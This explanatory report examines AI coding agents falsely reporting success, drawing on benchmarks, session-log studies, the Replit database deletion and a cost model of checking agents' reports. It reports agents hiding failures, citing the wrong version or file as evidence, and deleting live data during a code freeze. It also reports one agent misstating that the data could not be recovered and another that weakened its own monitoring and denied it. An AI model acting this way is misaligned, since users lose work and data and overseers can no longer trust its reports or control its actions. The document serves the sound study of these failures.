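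Neither account fits AppWorld as well, because the agents that failed easy tasks there were the most likely to report success. Many of those agents had looked things up, changed nothing and stopped. Failure to check seems a better explanation, and it may account for many of the false successes that Advani counted. It also explains how false reports pass from one agent to another. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

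Failure to check is a less convincing explanation for the false claims in OverclaimBench. The evidence against each one was already in the text available to the model, which only had to compare its list of files with the files it had opened. Missing one file out of many might be an honest mistake, but agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

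Guo and colleagues add a cause that lies partly outside the model. When a tool fails, the agent usually receives a short error message among many other results, and nothing stops it from carrying on. User requests and test tasks also tend to call for a finished product and seldom for an account of what went wrong. The fixed answer format supports this view, since changing only the request removed a substantial share of the concealment.

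OpenAI has tried to correct this habit in training by giving models tasks they could not complete and rewarding them for admitting it. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but in OverclaimBench they still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have taught them to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they skipped part of a task they could have completed.

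## Coding agents in real use: how developers treat reports and what false ones cost

When researchers test agents, their choice of tasks affects how often the agents overclaim. Records of ordinary work avoid this problem. They also show what happens after a false report, because a developer who needs the code often discovers that it doesn't work and tells the agent. Some developers let a logging tool publish their sessions with coding agents, which gives researchers unusually good records of these exchanges.

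Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent logs. They took one report from each session that had one and kept the 435 that described work on a task. They then compared each report's claims with the agent's log up to that point, counting a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

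This 37% is a share of all reports, including reports on work that succeeded, so it is not comparable with the false-success rates from tests, which count only failed tasks. It also counts an otherwise accurate report with a wrong number the same as a report of a repair that doesn't work. But the researchers did not call a claim unfaithful merely because the agent had not tested it, or when the log was inconclusive.

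### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues built their categories from a separate set of cases, in which the agent admitted that a claim was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it. They classified 339 such claims, putting a few in more than one category.

| Category | Claims | What the agent gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Whether the work is complete and does what the user needs |
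| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | What a check, a count or an action showed |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | What caused a problem, or how a tool behaves |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Which file, service or version a result belongs to |

A report can be wrong even when the agent has run a real check. One agent ran a linter, a program that looks for mistakes and untidy formatting in source code. The agent filtered the output down to a summary line, which gave the number of files checked and ended "No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." But the summary line means only that the linter changed nothing. The linter can print it even after finding errors, and a later check did find one. Yang and colleagues class this as a misreported observation.

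Another agent uploaded a repair for a live service and reported the service "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but the result showed that it had checked an older version of the code, which was still running. The new version had not started. This is misattributed evidence, a true result credited to the wrong version. Asking the agent whether it had checked the service would not have exposed the error, because it had checked the service and the user needed to know which version.

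Most of the claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the pull request (the proposed change that the user wanted updated) had not changed. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with and assured the user that it would start normally. The user tried it immediately and it hung. Faulty explanations were less common. One agent took a suggestion that an audio component might not pass on sound and stated it as fact, although none of its tests had singled out that component.

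The 69.3% covers only unfaithful claims that users caught and agents admitted. Overstated success may make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims, because it is probably easier to catch than the other kinds. A user who is told that a feature works will soon try it, but few users will recount files or test an explanation of a fault that has gone away.

### The cost of putting a false report right

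In 286 cases, Yang and colleagues could follow the conversation from the false report to the last step that dealt with it. Dealing with the report took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded time. Half the cases took three turns or fewer and less than six minutes, but a tenth took more than 32 minutes.

The minutes count the time when the model was responding or its tools were running, including time when the user could do something else. They leave out the time the user spent reading, testing and writing the next message. The number of turns is therefore a better guide to how often the user had to attend to a false report.

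Some of this burden would have arisen without any false report. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong place would have had to upload it again even if it had reported the problem itself. The false report added the time the user spent discovering the error and persuading the agent to look, and any harm from what the user did while believing the work was finished. Yang and colleagues could not separate these effects from the repair work. They also could not measure the harm from false reports that nobody challenged, which may be much larger in a single case.

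Small errors can also spread. One agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. The user asked how the list had grown so fast. By then the agent had written the wrong total into a status file, so it had to correct the file as well as its answer, and the file's correction had to go through a pull request to reach the main copy of the project. Agents that resume work in a later session rely on such files to learn what has been done, so they start from any error left there.

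The researchers also compared 849 user messages from these cases with 849 from other sessions. An AI model labelled the emotion in each message, and the researchers reviewed the labels. Users were dissatisfied in 40% of the messages about false reports and 18% of the others. The 40% fell to 31% when the researchers excluded the messages that first raised the problem. Some of the dissatisfaction was probably with faults in the software rather than the false reports, since the comparison messages did not come from sessions with equally serious faults.

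### How far the sample reaches

With 435 reports, chance could move the 37% by about 4.5 percentage points in either direction. The choice of developers matters more. SWE-chat contains sessions from public projects whose developers agreed to publish them, so it overrepresents early adopters and leaves out companies' private code. Some of the worst sessions may also be missing, because developers who gave up on a session may never have saved its log. Almost all the work in the collection is by one company's models. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that Anthropic's Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses they examined there.

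One researcher judged the claims and another verified the judgements, a weaker check than having two people judge independently. Yang and colleagues describe the 37% as a finding about their sampled reports, not an estimate for the whole collection.

### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues studied a larger set of logs, which includes the SWE-chat sessions and covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. They used an AI model, GPT-5.4, to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

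Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. In one episode, a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were complete. The developer's next message contained a database error, because the database lacked a column that the feature needed. The agent's check had missed the same gap as its original work, so the developer received a second false all clear.

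Agents rarely corrected themselves unprompted. The logs record the outcome of only 1,504 episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it did so without prompting. In the rest, the developer took over the work. People tend to report failures more often than they confirm successes, so the other 14,614 episodes may have ended well or badly.

In 90.50% of episodes the developer lost only time, effort or trust, but 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent repeatedly changed a login system's settings in ways that deleted users' data. The method can find only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned, and Tang and colleagues warn that the low rate of damage depends on developers catching mistakes in time. The severity ratings were also the least reliable part of the analysis, as the AI model agreed with the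 experts in only 64% of cases.

The number of episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share involving inaccurate self-reporting rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than honest reports. That may be right, but the trend is weak evidence for it, because the share could rise even as false reports per message became less frequent, if other complaints fell faster.

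A shift toward command-line sessions could also explain some of the rise. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.66% of the episodes in command-line sessions, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks, and 20.36% of those in code editors. Command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months. Within each group, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how many false reports go unchallenged. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting that Tang and colleagues had found in 5,785 SWE-chat sessions, or about 21 per 100 sessions. The 162 unfaithful reports from 500 sampled sessions amount to 32 per 100. If each session contained only one report, about a third of the unfaithful ones would have passed without a recorded objection. Sessions usually contain several, so the real share is probably higher.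 Some developers will have noticed the error and fixed it without comment, others will have thought it too trivial to mention, and the rest had no reason to doubt the false report.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users by default to approve each action, but they can let it work without asking. Anthropic studied how they use this choice, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces text from the study. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the figure is more than 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study. Over the same span, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from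 5% to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets the increase in automatic approval as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that manual approval is the default, so some users may have always wanted the agent to work more independently and changed the setting once they knew the product. The users who reach 750 sessions are also not representative, because those who were disappointed with the agent will mostly have stopped using it.

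Experienced users may interrupt more often partly because they stay alert. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. Some of the growth in interruptions may also come from the change of setting, since users who have switched approval off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong.

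Manual approval does not prove that anyone is checking, either. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, quotes an approval rate of 93% in discussing agents' permissions. A rate that high could come from careful users if nearly all the requests are harmless, or from users who click "yes" without reading.

### How developers review the work

To find out what developers do when they are not approving each step, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*) interviewed 17 people who used coding agents at work. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now. The sample is too small to show how common a habit is, but the people interviewed can explain their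 reasons for it.

The developers did much of their supervision before the agent began. They wrote standing instructions, listed commands the agent must never run, and worked out a plan with it. They also divided large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately, which limits the damage from a false report because a wrong "done" is easier to detect for one function than for a whole program.

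The developers seldom watched the agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and those who did only skimmed it. They relied instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were small, and an agent that finishes quickly leaves little to watch. Anthropic's data fit that explanation, since a typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds.

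Developers did most of their checking at the end, and how closely they checked depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line that would go into a larger system. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes made only for demonstration. Reading the code was slow because the developers had not written it, and each correction could alter other parts, so they had to read it all again. They used four shortcuts to cope.

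The developers judged the agent's work by its plan. If the plan looked right, several assumed that the agent had followed it, and one said that the steps in between didn't matter to him. But a plan shows only what the agent intended to do, just as the light at Three Mile Island showed only that the valve had been signalled to close.

They also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Passing tests are much better evidence than a summary if the agent ran them and they cover what the user needs. Several participants recognised that the value of a passing result depends on the quality of the tests, and one argued that a person should take full responsibility for them. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong place had first passed 225 tests, which did not cover the upload location. When the agent writes both the tests and the code, a misunderstanding of the task may affect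 both.

A third shortcut was to skim the agent's summary, its explanations or the names of the functions it had written. One developer compared the changes with the reasons the agent gave for them and was satisfied when they matched. This check can reveal that the agent did something other than what it described, but it cannot reveal a mistake that appears in both the changes and the explanation, just as the paper chart on the *Royal Majesty* could not reveal an error in the position the officers had copied onto it.

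Developers trusted the agent more when they knew less. One said that when the agent used a library he didn't know, he usually had to trust the agent. Another released a feature in a programming language he had learned within the past month, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the agents are right, but they will also agree if they misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

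Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does as fast as it works. Moray and Inagaki similarly defend operators who look at a reliable machine only occasionally. The argument is convincing as a reason to check selectively, but it does not justify relying on the agent most in unfamiliar areas, where the developer is least able to notice an error. Developers who cannot check everything should use the time they save elsewhere to check those areas, or ask a colleague.

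### Overtrust or a different way of checking

Users who approve more actions automatically may be trusting the agent too much, or they may have moved their checking to a point where it works better. Counts of approvals and interruptions can't distinguish the two, because they don't measure how many mistakes each way of checking catches.

Approving every step was arguably never an effective check. The commands that uploaded the work to the wrong place and filtered the linter's output would both have looked ordinary in an approval request. The errors became visible only when someone compared the result with the report. A developer who stops approving steps and uses the time to test the result may catch more mistakes. Programmers also keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo most bad edits. Lasting damage is rare in the logs, which supports a relaxed attitude to individual steps.

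But that argument works only if the developer tests the result, and in the interviews, many developers tested it with material that the agent supplied. Being able to interrupt an agent that is visibly going wrong does not help either, because a false report arrives after the agent has stopped.

Users also learn more from experience about an agent's actions than about its reports. They see a broken build or an unwanted edit almost immediately, but a false report can go unnoticed, like a miss by the waterworks alarm. Trust built over hundreds of sessions without visible trouble may therefore be well calibrated for what the agent does but too high for what it reports. On this evidence, it is reasonable to approve reversible work automatically, but not to accept the final report because the steps went smoothly.

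A developer who catches a false report has good reason to check the next few more closely, even if the agent has apologised. Tang and colleagues found problems in 52% of sessions that followed a session with a problem, compared with 34% of those that followed a problem-free session. The same kinds of problem, including inaccurate self-reports, tended to recur in the same project.

### The Replit database

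In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent more than 100 hours building an app with Replit's AI agent and posted about the work daily on social media. On 17 July he complained that the agent had spent the day covering up faults with invented data and false reports, including one about a unit test (an automatic check of a single part of a program). TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* gives the sequence of events.

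The next day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. Lemkin's team had assumed the agent was working on a test copy of the data, but at that time Replit used one database for testing and live use.

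When Lemkin asked directly whether it had deleted the database without permission, the agent said it had, and that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. It also said it had destroyed every version of the database, so Replit's rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier state, could not restore it. In a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, Lemkin wrote that he tried the rollback and it worked.

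The agent's statement about recovery was the reverse of a false all clear, because it reported a permanent loss where there was none. A user who believed it would have abandoned data that could still be saved. Soto (2025) explains in *Replit App History*, a post by the company that supplied Replit's databases, that Replit had added databases to its rollback function two months earlier and that the supplier typically kept the history for up to seven days. A user who believed the agent and waited a week might therefore have lost the data permanently.

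Checking would have taken little effort. Soto describes a preview that opens an earlier version of the app on a temporary copy of its database, without touching the live one. Lemkin could have used it to see whether the records were there before he changed anything. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's instructions, according to which a rollback includes changes to the database, and criticises Lemkin for believing the agent without reading them. The criticism is fair, since he had caught the agent in false reports a day earlier. He has accepted part of it, saying in Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

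There is a simpler explanation for the agent's statement about recovery than deception, which is how SaaStr's account presents the episode. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the agent had no access to the proper internal documentation. If so, it had no sound basis for any answer about recovery, and the truthful response would have been that it didn't know. The missing documentation less easily explains the false reports of the day before. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot tell how those reports came about.

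The agent's confession was no more reliable than its other reports. It described the loss as months of work, although the project was nine days old. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* adds that when Lemkin asked the agent to rate the disaster, it gave 95 out of 100, although he could restore the data. An agent may apologize because the user's angry question calls for an apology, so its confession does not warrant the trust that people tend to give a person, who usually has something to lose by confessing. Its claim that it panicked is also an unverified report about its own workings.

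Agents have also given false denials. In October 2026, OpenAI said that one of its agents had weakened its own monitoring and then denied it.

Within days, Replit began separating test databases from live ones, gave the agent access to the recovery documentation, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Access to the documentation makes a correct answer about recovery more likely, but users still have to decide whether to believe the answer. Separate databases protect the live data even when the agent ignores an instruction or misreports what it has done.

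## Skill, truthful reporting and unsupervised work: a worked calculation

Lemkin's agent failed at its task and also gave false reports about it. These are separate faults, and a user choosing between agents may have to accept more of one to get less of the other. The user can calculate when that is worthwhile from a few simple assumptions.

Write *p* for an agent's task success rate and *f* for its false-success rate, the share of failed tasks that it reports as successes. Assume for now that the agent reports every success as a success, that its errors are independent of each other, and that a check always reveals whether a task succeeded. Bayes' rule then gives

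value of "done" = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

### A skilled agent and a candid one

Agent A completes 95% of its tasks and reports success every time, so *p* = 0.95 and *f* = 1. Agent B completes 80% but admits nearly all its failures, so *p* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.05. The expected results for every 100 tasks are as follows.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 95 | 80 |
| Failures admitted | 0 | 19 |
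| Failures hidden | 5 | 1 |
| Reports of "done" | 100 | 81 |
| Value of "done" | 95% | 98.8% |

On the same number of tasks, B fails four times as often as A but reports a failure as "done" only a fifth as often. A's "done" leaves the probability of success at 95%, where it was before the report, so it is as uninformative as the silence of the dead alarm. B's "done" raises the probability of success from 80% to 98.8%.

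A is an extreme but plausible case. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts ended in a claim of completion. Engineers who design spacecraft electronics use 1 − *f*, which they call fault detection coverage. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) defines it as the probability of detecting a fault given that there is one. A's coverage is zero and B's is 95%.

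### The cost of checking, redoing and missing a failure

Let *c* be the cost of checking one report, *r* the cost of redoing a failed task, and *L* the total loss from a hidden failure that nobody catches.

Checking all 100 of A's reports costs 100*c*, and redoing the five failures costs 5*r*. Accepting the reports unchecked costs 5*L*, which is less only if *L* is below 20*c* + *r*. B reports success 81 times, once falsely, so accepting its reports costs less only if *L* is below 81*c* + *r*. If redoing a task costs little, these limits are about 20*c* for A and 81*c* for B, so when a hidden failure costs 50 times as much as a check, the user should check every report from A and none from B.

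At *L* = 50*c*, A costs 100*c* + 5*r* and B costs 50*c* + 19*r*. B saves 50*c* but leaves 14 more tasks to redo, so it is cheaper only if *r* is below about 3.6*c*.

Some real tasks fall close to that limit. *GDPval* (2025) compared the work of AI models with that of experienced professionals. On average, the professionals took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt at it, which makes *r* about 3.7*c*. In wages, the task cost $361 and the review $86, which makes *r* about 4.2*c*. At these ratios, A would take only about 2% less time than B and cost only about 7% less in wages, even though B fails four times as often.

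The comparison also depends on the stakes.

| Loss from a hidden failure | Cheapest way to use A | Cheapest way to use B | B is cheaper if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10*c* | Accept every report: 50*c* | Accept every "done": 10*c* + 19*r* | 2.1*c* |
| 50*c* | Check every report: 100*c* + 5*r* | Accept every "done": 50*c* + 19*r* | 3.6*c* |
| 200*c* | Check every report: 100*c* + 5*r* | Check every "done": 81*c* + 20*r* | 1.3*c* |

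When hidden failures do little harm, there is little to gain from avoiding them. When they do a lot of harm, the user checks everything, and B's admissions save only 19 checks. B's advantage is greatest when *L* is about 25*c*, and even there it disappears if redoing a task takes more effort than about 5.3 checks. Skill therefore matters whatever the stakes, because somebody has to redo what the agent fails to do.

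The comparison changes if the user can't check the work, for example because the agent works overnight and others act on its results before morning. The loss is then 5*L* with A and *L* + 19*r* with B, so B is better whenever the loss from a hidden failure is more than 4.75 times the loss from redoing a task.

B also has the advantage when checking takes nearly as much work as doing the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using under full review when checking is much cheaper than producing, as in copying fields from documents, but not when the work is mostly judgement. Suppose *c* = *r*, and a person would spend *r* on each task without an agent. Doing 100 tasks by hand then costs 100*c*. With *L* still at 50*c*, using A and checking everything costs 105*c*, while using B and accepting its reports costs 69*c*. Despite A's skill, using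 it with full checking costs more than doing the work by hand, while B saves almost a third.

An agent with A's skill and B's candour would hide one failure in every 400 tasks. At *L* = 50*c*, it would cost 12.5*c* + 4.75*r* per 100 tasks, over 87*c* less than A. Nearly all of that saving comes from checks the user no longer has to make.

### Twenty steps in a row

Long tasks increase the damage from hidden failures, because later steps build on earlier ones. If A carries out 20 dependent steps, the chance that none contains a hidden failure is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

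Suppose B retries a step whenever it reports a failure, until it reports success. Each final "done" is then right 98.8% of the time, and the chance of no hidden failure in 20 steps is about 78%. B needs nearly 25 attempts on average to finish those steps. With these retries, B is more likely than not to have a hidden failure by step 56, compared with step 14 for A. If a person perfectly repaired every failure B reported instead, the chance of no hidden failure in 20 steps would be 82%.

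The user could also let the agent run to the end and check only the final result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that work this way. An AI system carries out a chain of steps, a person verifies only the last one, and the system starts again until the chain succeeds. Under this approach, A would need an average of 2.8 runs, with a check after each, and B would need 1.3. Both are far fewer than the 21 checks needed to verify every step. But this works only if the final result reveals any earlier mistake and a failed run does no harm that starting again can't undo, such as sending a payment to the wrong person.

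For long tasks, correcting errors can matter more than making fewer of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model. The agent has a 3% chance per step of making an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming an irreversible failure. If the agent never corrects an error, it has about a 10% chance of completing 100 steps without an irreversible failure. If it has a 25% chance per step of correcting an existing error, that rises to about 60%. Halving the error rate without any correction would raise it only to about 31%.

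These numbers are illustrative, but the same study found that agents often could have noticed their errors. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise concludes that catching the first error before others build on it matters more for reliability over long tasks than lowering the error rate.

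### The same report on harder tasks

An agent's "done" becomes less reliable on harder tasks even if the agent reports the same share of its failures. If *f* is 0.5, moving from tasks with a 95% success rate to tasks with a 60% success rate lowers the chance that "done" is true from 97% to 75%.

| Task success rate | Value of "done" if *f* = 0.05 | If *f* = 0.5 | If *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 95% |
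| 80% | 98.8% | 88.9% | 80% |
| 60% | 96.8% | 75.0% | 60% |
| 30% | 89.6% | 46.2% | 30% |

The reports of an agent with a low false-success rate remain much more reliable on tasks it usually fails. About nine in ten of B's reports would still be right, compared with three in ten of A's.

How often agents admit failure may also change with difficulty. In AppWorld, agents hid 70% of their failures on hard tasks and 88% on easy ones. Even with more failures admitted on hard tasks, the chance that a "done" report is true would fall from 96% to 68% between the same two success rates.

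A single figure for an agent's reliability can hide this. Suppose a fifth of a user's tasks are hard, with a 60% success rate, the rest are easy, with a 95% success rate, and *f* is 0.5 for both. A report of success is then correct 94% of the time. A user who trusts every report at that level will be slightly too suspicious on easy tasks and much too trusting on hard ones. Of every 100 tasks, 94 end in a report of success, and six of those reports are false. Four of the six are among the 16 reports of success on hard tasks. Checking those 16 would catch two-thirds of the hidden failures with about a sixth of the work of checking all 94.

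This requires the user to know which tasks are hard for the agent. Task length is a rough guide. In *GDPval*, models did best against the professionals on tasks that took up to two hours and did steadily worse on longer ones. Users also tend to give an agent harder work after it has done well, so their trust may rise just as the agent's reports become less reliable.

### How little a good record says about honesty

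Suppose a user checks 300 tasks by an agent with a 95% success rate. About 15 will be failures. Even if the agent admitted all 15, the user has seen only 15 examples of how it reports failure. An agent that hid 18% of its failures would still have a 5% chance of admitting 15 in a row. At the usual 95% confidence, *f*, the share of failures the agent hides, could be as high as 18%. Hanley's rule gives 20% because it is accurate only above about 30 cases, as *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* notes.

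The audit still supports relying on the agent for tasks like those the user checked, since even at *f* = 18% it would hide a failure in fewer than one task in 100. But on tasks with a 60% success rate, an agent with the same *f* would hide about seven failures in 100 tasks, and about one in nine of its "done" reports would be false. The 300 accurate reports do little to rule this out because 285 of them were about successes.

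Showing that *f* is below 5% takes 59 failures, all admitted. A more skilled agent fails less often, so it takes more tasks to test its honesty. An agent with a 60% success rate produces 59 failures in about 150 tasks, compared with about 1,180 tasks at a 95% success rate and about 5,900 at 99%.

Calculations of audit sizes can therefore mislead if they count all tasks when only failed tasks are relevant. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether people understand research that AI has done for them. It calculates that if a quarter of audits fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failed audit. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that hides a quarter of its failures, but all 17 cases would have to be failed tasks. If the agent succeeds at 95% of its tasks, a user would have to check about 340 tasks to find 17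 failures.

A user who only wants to know whether to stop checking one kind of task can ignore *f* and count false reports. At *L* = 50*c*, when redoing the task takes little effort, accepting reports unchecked is worthwhile if fewer than 2% of them are false, and about 150 checks without a false report would establish that. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives the same rule from a model in which a person searches a draft for errors. If a missed error wastes ten hours and finding an error takes five minutes on average, the user needs 352 error-free drafts before it is safe to stop checking. In general, the user needs about 3*L*/*c* checks, which add up to about 3*L*, the loss from three hidden failures, however large or small the stakes.

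*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for limiting the share of errors that go uncaught without checking every decision. Each decision has a confidence score, which may come from a separate AI model. The user checks every decision that scores below a threshold and a random sample of the rest, and the method adjusts the threshold according to the errors found. With a limit of 5%, this would in effect reduce A's *f* from 1 to 0.05. If the score is unrelated to which decisions are wrong, however, the user would have to check about 95% of all decisions to achieve this. The guarantee also becomes weak when errors are rare, because the method can use only the errors that the checks find.

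### Imperfect checks

The calculation so far assumes that a check always finds a failure, which favours A, since its user depends on checks much more.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, show how easily people can overestimate a check. They planted 209 defects in agents' work, and their automatic checks caught all of them. They then planted defects of a new type without changing the checks, which missed 23.3%. The checks caught every defect in the first set because the researchers had already used that set to repair them.

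If the user's checks missed 23.3% of A's failures and *L* = 50*c*, A would cost about 158*c* + 3.8*r* instead of 100*c* + 5*r*. B, whose reports the user accepts unchecked, would still cost 50*c* + 19*r*, so B would be cheaper than A if *r* were below about 7*c*. At the ratios in *GDPval*, B would now be more than a fifth cheaper.

Weak checks do even less for long tasks. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) measured the automatic check in an AI business analyst sold by Dastidar's company, Leni. On spreadsheet tasks, the check caught about 20% of failures and repaired about 75% of those. If A had such a check at every step, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error would rise only from 36% to 42%. A false alarm may also lead the system to introduce errors into correct work.

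### Errors that come together

The assumption that errors are independent doesn't affect the average costs per 100 tasks, because five hidden failures cost the same whether they are spread out or clustered. But it greatly affects the 20-step figures. Suppose each step is certain to succeed in half of A's long tasks and has a 90% chance of success in the other half. The average success rate per step is still 95%, but the chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 56% instead of 36%.

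Real agents show a similar gap. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simulated business software, using single tasks and chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed about 35% of the 20-task chains, but it passed 72.7%. Wan and colleagues think the difference is partly real, because a model that copes with one part of a simulated system tends to cope with the rest. It is also partly due to their grading, which does not recheck every intermediate result. The 36% for A is therefore probably too low for many long tasks.

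The same test casts doubt on B's 78%, which relies on the agent admitting its failures and trying again. After excluding chains that no model could complete, Wan and colleagues examined 219 failed runs on 20-task chains. In just seven of them, the agent asked for clarification or reported that it was stuck.

Related errors make audits less informative too. If one broken tool caused all 15 failures in the audit of 300 tasks, the user has learned how the agent reports that problem but almost nothing about how it reports others.

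### Unequal losses and mistaken beliefs

Losses vary enormously, so a single value for *L* is a simplification. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. In *GDPval*, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

An average loss of 50*c* could consist of 97 failures in 100 that lose 10*c* each and three that lose about 1,340*c* each. A user who had experienced ten hidden failures would have a 74% chance of having seen only the smaller losses. That user would reasonably conclude that *L* was about 10*c* and stop checking A's reports, even though checking them would more than halve the average loss if tasks are easy to redo. Estimating *L* from what the agent could do with its access, rather than from the failures so far, avoids this mistake.

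The user also needs to know roughly how often reports are false. Lijo tested the effect of a mistaken belief on an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs drafted by another model. The instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes of work and a missed error as ten hours, so checking was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When told the true error rate, the reviewer mostly checked nothing at 2% and checked everything at 10% and above. When the true rate was 30% but the reviewer was told 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The experiment used one AI model and did not test people, but it shows how a reviewer can make a decision that is sensible for the error rate it believes but wrong for the true one.

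In Lijo's model, a person who thinks an agent's errors are ten times rarer than they are loses almost five times as much as one who thinks they are ten times more common than they are. A user who is unsure about an agent should therefore check somewhat more than the best estimate of its error rate would justify.

Even a user with accurate beliefs may check too little if someone else bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose whether to delegate a task and how carefully to verify the result, while their employer bears costs of its own. In the model, small differences in workers' ability to find errors can make them switch abruptly between careful checking and none, and a better AI system can lower the quality of some workers' output because they stop checking. In the example with A, suppose an employee bears a tenth of the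 loss from a hidden failure, or 5*c*. Accepting every report is then the employee's cheapest choice, but it costs the firm 250*c* per 100 tasks instead of 100*c* + 5*r*.

### Candour that changes

The model also assumes that the agent never reports a success as a failure. An agent that always reported failure would have *f* = 0 but be useless. If B wrongly reported failure on a tenth of its successes, the user would redo eight more tasks per 100, and at *L* = 50*c*, B would be cheaper than A only if *r* were below about 2.3*c*. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures, and scores this separately from its average success.

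Finally, *f* may change once the user stops checking. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025), a theoretical study, points out that an agent may misreport to get its proposal accepted if it knows the other party will simply believe its reports. Even without such reasoning, an AI agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test could cause an audit to underestimate *f*.

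## Methods for making agents' reports reliable

A user can rely more on an agent's "done" if they choose an agent that fails less often, or if fewer of its failures reach them as reported successes. Four methods aim to prevent or catch these false reports: attaching evidence to the report, checking the result without relying on the report, searching the report for false claims, and training the agent to report truthfully.

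### Reports that carry evidence

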